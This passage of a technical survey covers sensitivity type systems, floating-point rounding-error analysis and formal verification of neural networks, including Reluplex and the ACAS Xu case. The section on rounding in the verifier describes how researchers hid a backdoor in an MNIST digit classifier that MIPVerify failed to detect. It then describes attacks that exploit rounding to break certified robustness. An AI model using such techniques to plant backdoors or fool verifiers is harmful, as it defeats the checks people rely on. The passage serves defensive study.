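Later systems moved beyond purely functional programs. *Fuzzi* (2019) adapted the rules to programs with assignments and was used to implement four private machine-learning algorithms. *Forte* (Abuah, 2026) adapted them to Rust, where a function can change its caller's variables through references. A sensitivity bound can then be wrong if two references point to the same variable. Suppose a function adds q to p and is declared to leave q unchanged. If a caller passes x as both p and q, x doubles, but a type checker that relies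 on the declaration would still record x's old sensitivity. Rust's compiler prevents this by rejecting two simultaneous references through which a program could change the same variable. Abuah proved that the type system is sound with this restriction and unsound without it.

A mistake in a sensitivity bound is easy to miss because the program still runs and its output looks plausible. For example, suppose a program limits ages to the range from 0 to 100 and adds them up. The sum has sensitivity 100, because replacing one person's record can change that person's age from 0 to 100. A programmer might mistakenly use 1 because limiting a number to a range is 1-Lipschitz. With ε = 0.1, the noise would then have a scale of 10 instead of 1,000. The true privacy loss would be 10, which allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of about 22,000.

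Forte rejects this mistake. OpenDP, an open-source library for private statistics, contains 68 handwritten sensitivity bounds for its data transformations, and Abuah found written proofs for only 14. Forte's bounds matched the library's in the programs Abuah rewrote for the test. However, 31 of the 68 depend on a separate data-processing engine that Forte can't yet analyse.

Forte still requires every branch condition to depend only on public data, so two runs on neighbouring databases always take the same branch. This restriction suits private statistics, where much of the control flow depends on public quantities such as the number of records, but it would exclude most of the control software discussed in the earlier sections.

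### Types for rounding errors

Kellison and Hsu's *Numerical Fuzz* (2024) adds a second number to the types, which bounds the rounding error. It measures the distance between two numbers of the same sign by |ln(x/y)|, which is close to the relative error when errors are small. Using this distance also changes which programs have finite sensitivity. For example, squaring doubles |ln(x/y)|, so it is 2-Lipschitz under this distance, although it is not K-Lipschitz for any K under the ordinary one.

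To compute x⁴, a program can square x, round the result, square it again and round again. If each rounding adds an error of at most u, the second squaring doubles the first error to 2u and the last rounding adds another u, for a total of 3u. An error of v in the input adds another 4v. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes combining sensitivity with local rounding error in this way as a well-established method, which the type system automates. Kellison and Hsu's prototype found bounds competitive with those of other tools and was often much faster.

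Relative error is a poor measure when the exact result is 0 or close to it. The dot product of two perpendicular vectors is 0, so any rounding error is infinitely large in relative terms. *Bean* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the backward error, which is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed result exactly right. Here ε is now the largest error of one operation. For vectors with two entries, *Bean* splits the error of each multiplication equally between its two factors, giving each ε/2, and the addition contributes another ε. The computed dot product is therefore the exact dot product of two vectors whose entries differ from the original entries by at most 3ε/2.

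Bean tracks backward error rather than sensitivity, but numerical analysts use the two together. They bound the error in a result by multiplying the backward error by the problem's condition number, which measures how sensitive the exact answer is to its input. Bean forbids using a variable more than once if the variable carries backward error, whereas Fuzz allows repeated uses and adds them up. If a program computes both 3x and 7x, the rounded value of 3x may be the exact result for a slightly larger x, and the rounded value of 7x the exact result for a slightly smaller one, so no single changed input would give both results exactly.

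### Types for neural networks

Recent proposals for neural networks put the robustness claim into the type. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), local robustness can be seen as a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached. The input type might be "vectors within δ of x₀", and the output type "vectors within ε of f(x₀)". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes writing both the network and the claims about it in a single language with dependent types, which are types that can refer to values in the program. None of the tools the paper compares has all five language features it recommends, which include a rigorous semantics and proof certificates.

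Such a type can state that the example network's output stays below 2.4 on its square of inputs, which a sensitivity type can't prove. But counting uses is no longer enough to check this. The type checker needs a proof that covers the whole square, produced by a method that can reason about which units are on.

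## When computer arithmetic sends a program down another branch

The continuity proofs and slope bounds described earlier assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The error is usually tiny, but it can change the outcome of a test and send the program down a different branch.

Boussu, Kosmatov and Védrine (2024), in *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm*, found an example in an industrial route planner. To find a position in a grid, the planner divides 0.5 by 0.005 and drops the fractional part of the result. The computer can't store 0.005 exactly, so it uses a slightly larger number. Exact division of the stored numbers would give just under 100, and therefore position 99. But the computer rounds the quotient up to 100, which gives the position the programmer intended.

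A test is unstable for an input if the computed run and the exact run take different branches there. Goubault and Putot took the term from CADNA, a tool that estimates rounding errors, and reported that all existing analyses of rounding error assumed stable tests. Their own tool, FLUCTUAT, printed a warning when a test might be unstable, but its error bound could then be too small. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* explains that Numerical Fuzz, from the previous section, can also bound the error of a conditional only if both runs take the same branch, for example because the test depends on a parameter that carries no rounding error. In 2013, Goubault and Putot published an analysis that does not assume stable tests.

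### Noise symbols and zonotopes

Intervals are too crude for this analysis because they lose track of how variables are related, so FLUCTUAT uses affine forms instead. An affine form is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = c + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ.

The weights are known numbers. Each noise symbol stands for an independent source of uncertainty and can take any value from −1 to 1, so x is at most |a₁| + … + |aₙ| away from c. For example, a number between 0 and 1 is written as 0.5 + 0.5s₁. Subtracting this expression from itself gives exactly 0, because both copies contain the same symbol.

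Sums of affine forms are exact, but products need an approximation. If x = 2 + s₁, then x² = 4 + 4s₁ + s₁². The last term lies between 0 and 1, so FLUCTUAT replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5s₂, where s₂ is a new noise symbol. The result, 4.5 + 4s₁ + 0.5s₂, ranges from 0 to 9, while the true range is 1 to 9.

When several variables share noise symbols, the combinations of values they can take form a zonotope. For x = s₁ and y = s₁ + 0.5s₂, the zonotope is a parallelogram in which y is never more than 0.5 away from x. Separate intervals for x and y would allow the whole surrounding rectangle, including x = −1 with y = 1.5. More noise symbols give the shape more pairs of parallel sides. A later section covers the use of zonotopes to analyse neural networks.

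### The error that an unstable test adds

Goubault and Putot explain their method with a short program:

```
if x <= 2 then y := x + 2
else y := x
```

The exact value of x lies between 1 and 3, and the computed value is larger by a small amount u. The exact value is therefore 2 + s and the computed one is 2 + s + u. FLUCTUAT works out the branch conditions separately for the two runs, but expresses both in terms of s:

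| Branch | The exact run takes it if | The computed run takes it if |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 | s ≤ 0 | s ≤ −u |
| x > 2 | s > 0 | s > −u |

The exact run takes the upper branch and the computed run takes the lower one when −u < s ≤ 0, that is, when the exact x is above 2 − u and at most 2. The opposite case is impossible because s would have to be both positive and at most −u.

For these inputs, the exact y is 4 + s and the computed y is 2 + s + u. FLUCTUAT separates this difference into an ordinary error of u, carried over from x, and a discontinuity error of −2, which it adds only when −u < s ≤ 0. For example, if u is 0.001 and the exact x is 1.9995, the exact y is 3.9995. The computed x is 2.0005, so the computed y is also 2.0005. The older analysis would have put the error in y at about 0.001.

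An unstable test does little harm if the two branches nearly agree. Goubault and Putot's second example computes the distance between two numbers:

```
if x < y then t := y - x
else t := x - y
```

Suppose x and y each have an error of at most u. The exact run can take the first branch while the computed run takes the second only if x − y lies between −2u and 0. In that range, the two formulas differ by less than 4u, so the discontinuity error shrinks with the input error, and the program is robust. The continuity analysis compares the branches only where x equals y, whereas FLUCTUAT compares them over a thin strip on either side.

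The bound is somewhat loose. Added to an ordinary error of up to 2u, it allows a total error of 6u. The true error is at most 2u, ignoring the rounding of the subtraction itself, because absolute value is 1-Lipschitz.

Non-linear code near a test can make the analysis report a jump that doesn't exist. If both branches of the first example also compute x², there is no jump at x = 2. But FLUCTUAT approximates the square separately in each branch, and at x = 2 both approximations allow any value from 3.75 to 4, so the analysis would report a possible jump of 0.25. Goubault and Putot avoid this by using a tighter approximation close to the boundary, where the new noise symbol depends on s.

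### Results on control code

Besides the transmission controller discussed earlier, Goubault and Putot analysed an interpolator of a kind common in embedded software. It has three linear pieces that meet at their ends, and its steepest slope is 2.25. With an input error of up to 0.00001, FLUCTUAT proved that the output error lies between −0.000035 and 0.000024. The steepest slope alone can turn that input error into an output error of 0.0000225, so the unstable tests added little to the bound.

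A square root routine adapted from industrial code uses one polynomial for inputs below 2 and another from 2 upwards. At 2, the first gives 1.4375 and the second about 1.4142, so the output jumps by 0.0233. For an input error of up to 0.001, the old version of FLUCTUAT put the output error between −0.00053 and 0.00009, missing an error more than 40 times the size of its bound. The new version puts it between about −0.039 and 0.039, limits that are less than twice the size of the real jump.

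In Goubault and Putot's last example, an unstable test controls a loop. The program approximates the square root of a number between 16 and 16.002 and stops when two successive approximations are close enough. FLUCTUAT proved that with exact arithmetic the loop always stops after six iterations, with a result within about 0.00000001 of the true root. In single precision, the error bound rises to about 0.0000012, mainly because of the loop test. This bound applies only when the program stops, and they report that for some inputs in the range it never does.

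### Rounding as an interval

Chen and colleagues kept the method of comparing pairs of paths through self-composition and added rounding to it. In single precision, rounding a number z gives a result in

[1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³] · z + [−2⁻¹⁴⁹, 2⁻¹⁴⁹].

The first interval allows an error of about one part in eight million. The second covers numbers so close to 0 that they have fewer significant digits. The formula holds whether the computer rounds to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero.

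Applying it to every operation turns each path's constraint and output formula into linear expressions with intervals as coefficients. If the program multiplies two variables, Chen and colleagues replace one of them with its range. Solving an interval linear program then gives the largest output change for a pair of paths. The sign of each variable determines which end of its coefficient's interval gives the worst case, so a problem with n variables may require solving 2ⁿ ordinary linear programs, one for each combination of signs.

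Their main example is the continuous program from the section on path pairs, which returns x + 1001 when x is below 1.001 and 1001 · x otherwise. For an input change of 0.1, their tool RAFP calculated in 34 milliseconds that rounding raises the largest output change from 100.1 to about 100.1002.

However, this figure can't hold for all inputs, because the printed problem sets no upper limit on x and the rounding error of a product grows with the product. When x is near 1,000, the output is about a million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart. The extra 0.0002 fits inputs close to the branch point, where two roundings of a number near 1,002 can add about that much.

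For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran CBMC, a model checker that represents each floating-point operation exactly, bit by bit. It did not finish this example within an hour. On a program that returns the larger of two numbers, CBMC took 16 seconds and RAFP 55 milliseconds.

Rounding can even make a program give two different answers for the same input. Single precision can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding down gives 2²⁴ and rounding up gives 2²⁴ + 2, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves either 0 or 2. Chen and colleagues show the effect on a standard computational geometry routine that determines which side of a line a point lies on. The routine computes a number that is positive on one side, negative on the other and zero on the line, and returns 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. If the point is almost on the line, rounding can change the sign. RAFP reports that two runs on the same input with different rounding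 modes can return answers that differ by 2, placing the point on opposite sides of the line.

A common remedy is to return 0 whenever the computed number is within some margin of zero, here 0.000015. The answer can still jump, but only between 0 and one of the sides. RAFP proved this for input changes of up to a thousandth of the margin. For changes of up to a tenth of the margin, it could not rule out a jump of 2. CBMC could rule it out, but only for rounding to the nearest number, and it took 26 seconds compared with RAFP's 75 milliseconds.

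### Precision, cost and failing inputs

| | FLUCTUAT | RAFP | CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | a computed run with an exact run | two computed runs | two computed runs |
| Gives | a bound on the error | a bound on the output change | a yes or no for one chosen ε |
| Precision | can be loose, especially for non-linear code | can be loose | exact, for one rounding mode |
| Main cost | one merged description after each branch | every pair of paths | a search over individual bits |
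| Failing input | only the range where a test may be unstable | a suspected pair at best | yes, with the full execution |

RAFP's linear programs produce a pair of inputs, but the largest change they compute may depend on a combination of rounding errors that never occurs, so checking it requires running the analyzed program on those inputs.

FLUCTUAT's results also imply a form of robustness, because they bound the difference between two computed outputs. Suppose an input error of at most δ never moves the computed output more than ε from the exact one. Two inputs that are 2δ apart are each within δ of the point halfway between them, so their computed outputs are at most 2ε apart.

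### Later work on unstable tests

Some later tools again compare pairs of paths to measure the jump in the result at an unstable test. Das, Tirpankar and colleagues presented one such tool, Seesaw, in *Robustness Analysis of Loop-Free Floating-Point Programs via Symbolic Automatic Differentiation* (2021). Seesaw loosens each branch condition by its rounding error. Where the loosened conditions of two paths overlap, the program might follow either path, and Seesaw searches for the largest difference between their results.

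The overlap usually has a curved shape, but Seesaw's optimiser can only search boxes, so Das and colleagues cover the relevant region with many small boxes. On one benchmark, this lowered the bound on the jump from 51.62 to 0.01. Ten million random tests found no jump above 0.0000004, so even the better bound may be far too high. FLUCTUAT was much faster, at under 0.1 seconds per program, but the version they tested reported only that a branch test was unstable, not the size of the jump.

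*SATIRE* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) extended this work to programs that mix single and double precision. Its opening example returns 0.1 · x₁ if x₁² + x₂² is at most 10, and 0.2 · x₂ otherwise, for inputs between 0.1 and 5. Going from single to double precision makes unstable inputs rarer, shrinking the zone in which the test is unstable from about 0.000006 to 0.00000000000001, but the reported jump in the output stays at 0.99.

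The 0.99 is an overestimate. The two formulas differ by that much at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, where the sum of squares is about 25 and the test is stable. On the boundary, they differ by at most about 0.62.

A bound on the jump is useless for a program that answers only yes or no, because a wrong answer is always off by 1. *Discrete Choice in the Presence of Numerical Uncertainties*, by Lohar, Darulova and colleagues, instead bounds the probability of a wrong answer. One of its example programs raises an alarm if −x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₃ is at most 0, with each input uniformly distributed between −15 and 15. With 16-bit arithmetic, the computed value can be off by up to about 0.204, so the answer can be wrong only if the exact value is within about 0.204 of 0.

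An exact probability solver found no answer within 20 minutes, and a standard static analysis returned a probability of 1 in under a second. Lohar and colleagues divided the inputs into small boxes, discarded those that could not lead to a value near 0, and obtained a bound of 0.0706 in 155 seconds. This bound is safe but high, since direct integration gives a probability of about 0.002 that the value is that close to 0.

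*Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) describes how to rewrite a program automatically so that it detects unstable tests while it runs. In Goubault and Putot's first example, the rewritten program would take the upper branch if the computed x is at most 2 − u, take the lower one if it is above 2 + u, and otherwise return a warning. A theorem guarantees that whenever the rewritten program returns a result, the original program takes the same path as it would in exact arithmetic. In aviation, a wrong branch could make two aircraft choose uncoordinated avoidance manoeuvres or put a drone on the wrong side of a geofence (Titolo 2020). According to NASA's *PRECiSA* page, the agency's tools now generate C code from a specification in real numbers, together with machine-checkable proofs of the rounding error bounds.

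Most of these methods cannot yet handle large programs. The route planner with the grid positions has more than 6,200 lines of code, and Boussu and colleagues tested it on a grid of 200 by 200 points. CADNA, which forces all its runs down the same branch, reported a tiny error in the cost of the route but also warned of 482,538 unstable branchings. When another tool rounded each operation up or down at random, ten runs gave routes of 300 to 324 points. With so many unstable tests, the planner would probably return a warning every time if it were rewritten in the way just described.

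To get a guaranteed bound, Boussu and colleagues used FLDLib. *Abstract Compilation for Verification of Numerical Accuracy Properties* (2019) describes FLDLib as an open-source library that builds on an analysis first developed for FLUCTUAT. On a single path through the planner, FLDLib encountered 351,296 unstable tests, which could lead to 2³⁵¹²⁹⁶ paths. It covered four of them in just under two hours, and four in a second experiment that took more than 17 hours. On these paths, rounding changed the cost by less than a trillionth. The random runs suggested a change of about 0.001, and Boussu and colleagues could not yet tell which figure was closer to the truth. They were extending FLDLib to merge the two branches right after each unstable test, so that a grid position could have the value "100 or 99" for the rest of the run.

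## Proving claims about neural networks with constraint solvers

In 2010, the year of the first continuity proofs for programs, Pulina and Tacchella proved a bound on a small neural network's output in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. As far as they knew, nobody had formally verified this kind of machine learning before. Industry used neural networks only in the least critical safety systems, mainly because engineers had no effective way to rule out a dangerous output.

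### A robot arm and three hidden units

The network takes the angles of the six joints of an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500, and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It has three units between its inputs and its output. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. Its typical error on examples left out of training was 0.024 metres. They wanted to prove that its prediction stays within a chosen range for all joint angles it could receive.

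The units use the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU. Exponentials are hard for solvers to handle, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes of width p. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, which makes σ 1/4-Lipschitz in the terms of the earlier sections. It therefore rises by at most p/4 across a box, so boxes of height p/4 are a sound description of the curve. With p = 0.5, the box for r between 0 and 0.5 extends from 0.5 to 0.625, while σ reaches only about 0.622.

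Their tool then repeats three steps:

1. A solver searches for inputs that could take the network out of the range if each unit may return any value in its box. If there are none, the real network can't leave the range either, which proves the claim.
2. If the solver finds a small region of such inputs, the tool runs the real network on the region's midpoint. If the output is out of range, the claim is false.
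3. Otherwise the tool treats the counterexample as a false alarm caused by the boxes. It divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

The tool proved in 11 rounds and six seconds that the prediction always stays between −0.575 and 0.575 metres. It also found joint angles for which the prediction falls outside the range from −0.55 to 0.55 metres. A network with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres could therefore predict a position 20 centimetres beyond anything in its training data.

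Starting with wide boxes saves a lot of time. For an easier range, one check took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

The false alarms also helped improve the network. Pulina and Tacchella added two of them to the training data, with the correct positions from the simulator, and could then prove a range of ±0.355. When they used a random example in place of the second false alarm, the tightest range they could prove varied from ±0.4 to ±0.56, depending on the example.

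### Adversarial examples

In late 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a very small, carefully chosen change to an input can make a neural network give the wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) credit the 2013 discovery with motivating a lot of research, including much of the work on verification.

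ReLU networks can fail this way even though they are continuous, because a continuous function can be steep. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the sum by 7.84, although the L-infinity distance between the two images is only 0.1.

Pulina and Tacchella had bounded the output of a tiny network over its whole input range. After the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers wanted to prove local robustness around a given image, for networks with hundreds or thousands of units. One early method considered only neighbourhoods so small that no unit switches on or off. For a program, this would amount to checking a single control-flow path and ignoring every perturbation that leaves it.

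### Four patterns and four maxima

An exact method has to account for every activation pattern that the allowed inputs can produce. The example network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has four activation patterns. The claim is that f is at most 2.4 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | f on these inputs | Largest value |
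|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | −2x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | 0, at (0, 0) |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0 | 0, at (0, 0) |

The table includes boundary inputs under both neighbouring patterns, which does not affect the result because the two branches of ReLU agree there. The largest value across all patterns is 2, which proves that f ≤ 2.4. The method would also refute a false claim such as f ≤ 1.9, with (1, −1) as the counterexample.

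This applies the path-by-path analysis of the earlier sections to a network. Each activation pattern is a path, with its path constraint in the third column and its output formula in the fourth. Each maximum can be found by solving a linear program, and a local claim requires checking only single patterns, not pairs. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

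### Repairing units before splitting on them

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids going through most of the patterns. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a list of linear equations and, for each variable, a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value. It moves any value that is out of bounds back within them, one at a time, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when an equation and the bounds on its variables show that no solution exists.

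Reluplex gives each unit two variables, u for its input sum and v for its output. It lets v differ from ReLU(u) and repairs the mismatch later, just as simplex does with variables that are out of bounds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They say the output always equals the input, but their equations give the input's absolute value. Reluplex has to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. The constraints are u₁ = x, u₂ = −x and y = v₁ + v₂, and all variables start at 0.

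1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. To make v₁ + v₂ equal y again, it raises v₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has u₁ = 0 and v₁ = 0.5, which ReLU doesn't allow, so Reluplex raises u₁ to 0.5.
4. To restore u₁ = x, it sets x to 0.5.
5. To restore u₂ = −x, it sets u₂ to −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative sum.

Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex never had to consider the cases "on" and "off" separately.

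Repairs alone may go on forever, so Reluplex sometimes has to split the problem into two cases, one where a unit is on and one where it is off. Katz and colleagues made it split on a unit only after five repairs to that unit. Each split adds a constraint, which may narrow the bounds on other units. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is always positive, the unit is always on and needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds were often enough to settle all the others.

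When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the splits responsible. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three at once instead of trying their other cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But a method that quickly solved every verification problem would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

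The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C. For the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ of a clause, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results for all n clauses. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when the sum can reach n.

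This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. If all variables were 0.5, the terms of every clause would add up to 1.5, so every clause would count as true. Katz and colleagues try to rule this out by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for some tiny ε. The expression is 0 when x is 0.5, so this requirement doesn't exclude that value.

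Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead repairs the proof, so the theorem holds. For x between 0 and 1, the left side equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, so it can't be used to predict how long a solver will take on a network trained for a real task.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The main test for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and this size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: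 "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

| Claim | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
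| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| With a large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The last result gave the engineers a specific input on which the network's output differed from the original table's. They had already seen such differences in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had instead tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

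Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. At one input, Reluplex proved in six seconds that perturbations of up to 0.01 never change the advice, but took four hours to prove the same for perturbations of up to 0.1. At another input, the advice was robust to perturbations of 0.025 but not to 0.05.

They could prove global robustness only for small networks. They placed two copies of the network side by side, which is equivalent to self-composition, and could not limit the search to a small neighbourhood.

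### The mixed-integer encoding

The other exact method describes each unit with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that the sum u going into a unit lies between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive. The output v must then satisfy

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ u,  v ≤ U · z,  v ≤ u − L · (1 − z).

These constraints force v to equal u when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. For the first unit of the example network, L is −1 and U is 3.

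Solvers for such mixed-integer problems already existed for other purposes. They first let z take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, the solver can discard a group of activation patterns at once.

The looser problem is closer to the real one when L and U are tight. MIPVerify, a tool by Tjeng and colleagues, therefore tightens the bounds first. It starts with interval arithmetic, improves the result with linear programs, and finally tries to solve the mixed-integer problem itself for a limited time. A unit whose bounds show that it is always on or always off needs no z.

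Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial solver Gurobi and four general SMT solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit, two of the SMT solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Katz and colleagues blamed the SMT solvers' poor results partly on exact arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which is at least ten times as fast but introduces rounding errors.

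### No citations to the program-robustness papers

Patterns resemble paths, but the network researchers' citations don't suggest that they learned from the work on programs. Pulina and Tacchella cite 18 works, including Cousot and Cousot's paper on abstract interpretation and a well-known method for refining abstractions, but none on the robustness of programs. The 2009 analysis of path pairs and the 2010 continuity proofs were probably too recent to have influenced them.

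Katz and colleagues had more time to find that work, but their 34 references include neither it nor any work on self-composition. They do cite Pulina and Tacchella, Szegedy and colleagues, and many papers on SMT solving and linear programming. A missing citation doesn't prove that someone hadn't read a paper, but both groups could have reached their methods from the shared tools alone, so independent rediscovery is more likely.

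Some people moved between the two fields. Majumdar and Saha wrote the 2009 paper on path pairs. Majumdar also co-edited the conference volume in which *Reluplex* appeared, and Saha later worked on verifying networks that use only integers (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*).

### Rounding in the verifier

These constraint solvers are exact only if both the solver and the network compute with real numbers, but in practice both round their results. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it was too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

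Zombori and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit rounding in the verifier. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 is rounded to 10²⁰. Computing 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives the correct 2020. The researchers built a network in which one unit adds a huge number, its negative and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the unit outputs 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general solver, whose order of operations is hard to control. With each of the three solvers the researchers tried, MIPVerify wrongly treated the unit's output as 0.

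They used this unit to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The top left pixel is black in all these images. If its brightness rises above 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network gives the next digit instead of the correct one. Every test image is therefore vulnerable when each pixel may change by 0.1. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were vulnerable, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

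As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This doesn't affect the network's accuracy, but the two huge numbers no longer cancel. About half the time, the backdoor then stops working altogether. In a test where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, so this defence doesn't make the verifier sound.

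### Rounding in the network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks without changing them. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust. Then they used the verifier to find the nearby image for which the correct label had the smallest margin over the others. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that image's pixels, staying within the allowed distance, until rounding error made the network misclassify the image.

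The attack was tested on 32 MNIST images and 32 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with five common ways of computing the same network. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them with photographs. The five versions make different rounding errors, so a proof that holds for one may fail for another.

The failures differ from the unstable tests in the previous section. The harmful test here is the final choice of label. If rounding switches a ReLU unit on or off, the output hardly changes, because the two branches agree at 0. Jia and Rinard saw the scores fluctuate even when no unit switched, because many small errors added up.

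Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier bounds slopes instead of solving constraints, but it too assumes that the network doesn't round. For three normally trained networks, Murray found no certified test image that failed at the usual perturbation sizes.

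Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. With exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. In single precision, adding such a large number rounds away part of each unit's original value. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 as robust. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labels differently.

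The two results suggest that rounding rarely invalidates a proof about a normally trained network and a typical image. Rounding matters much more when an attacker can choose the images or supply the network, and a company seeking certification for its network may have a reason to cheat.

### Ways to account for rounding

Jia and Rinard point out that lowering the certified distance slightly, say from 0.1 to 0.09999, gives no guarantee, because the rounding error may be much larger than the margin. They suggest making the verifier round every bound in the safe direction, or using quantised networks, whose values are restricted to a limited set so that the verifier can reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly. Mistry and colleagues follow the second suggestion with a mixed-integer encoding that models a quantised network bit by bit.

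Murray instead calculates how much rounding can change the scores for any input in the neighbourhood, and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough to cover that change as well. The theory builds on LAProof, a library of machine-checked proofs about rounding. Kellison, who also co-wrote *Numerical Fuzz*, wrote LAProof with others. Murray developed the new proofs with the help of AI models and checked the definitions and main theorem statements personally.

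This extra margin reduces the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier can prove robust. On MNIST, the share falls only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raises it to 27.52%.

Another approach treats the network as an ordinary program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues write networks as C code, which fixes every operation and its order, and give the code to software verifiers. This approach uses the methods of the earlier sections and has the same difficulty with large programs. Murray reports that the largest network in their benchmark has 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of the problems.

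According to Murray, most of the leading verifiers, including Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still assume real arithmetic. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot also describe a significant gap between the soundness of these methods in theory and in practice, and propose using constraint programming to close it.

### Proofs that a small program can check

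If a verifier reports no counterexample, users have to trust a large, complicated program. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

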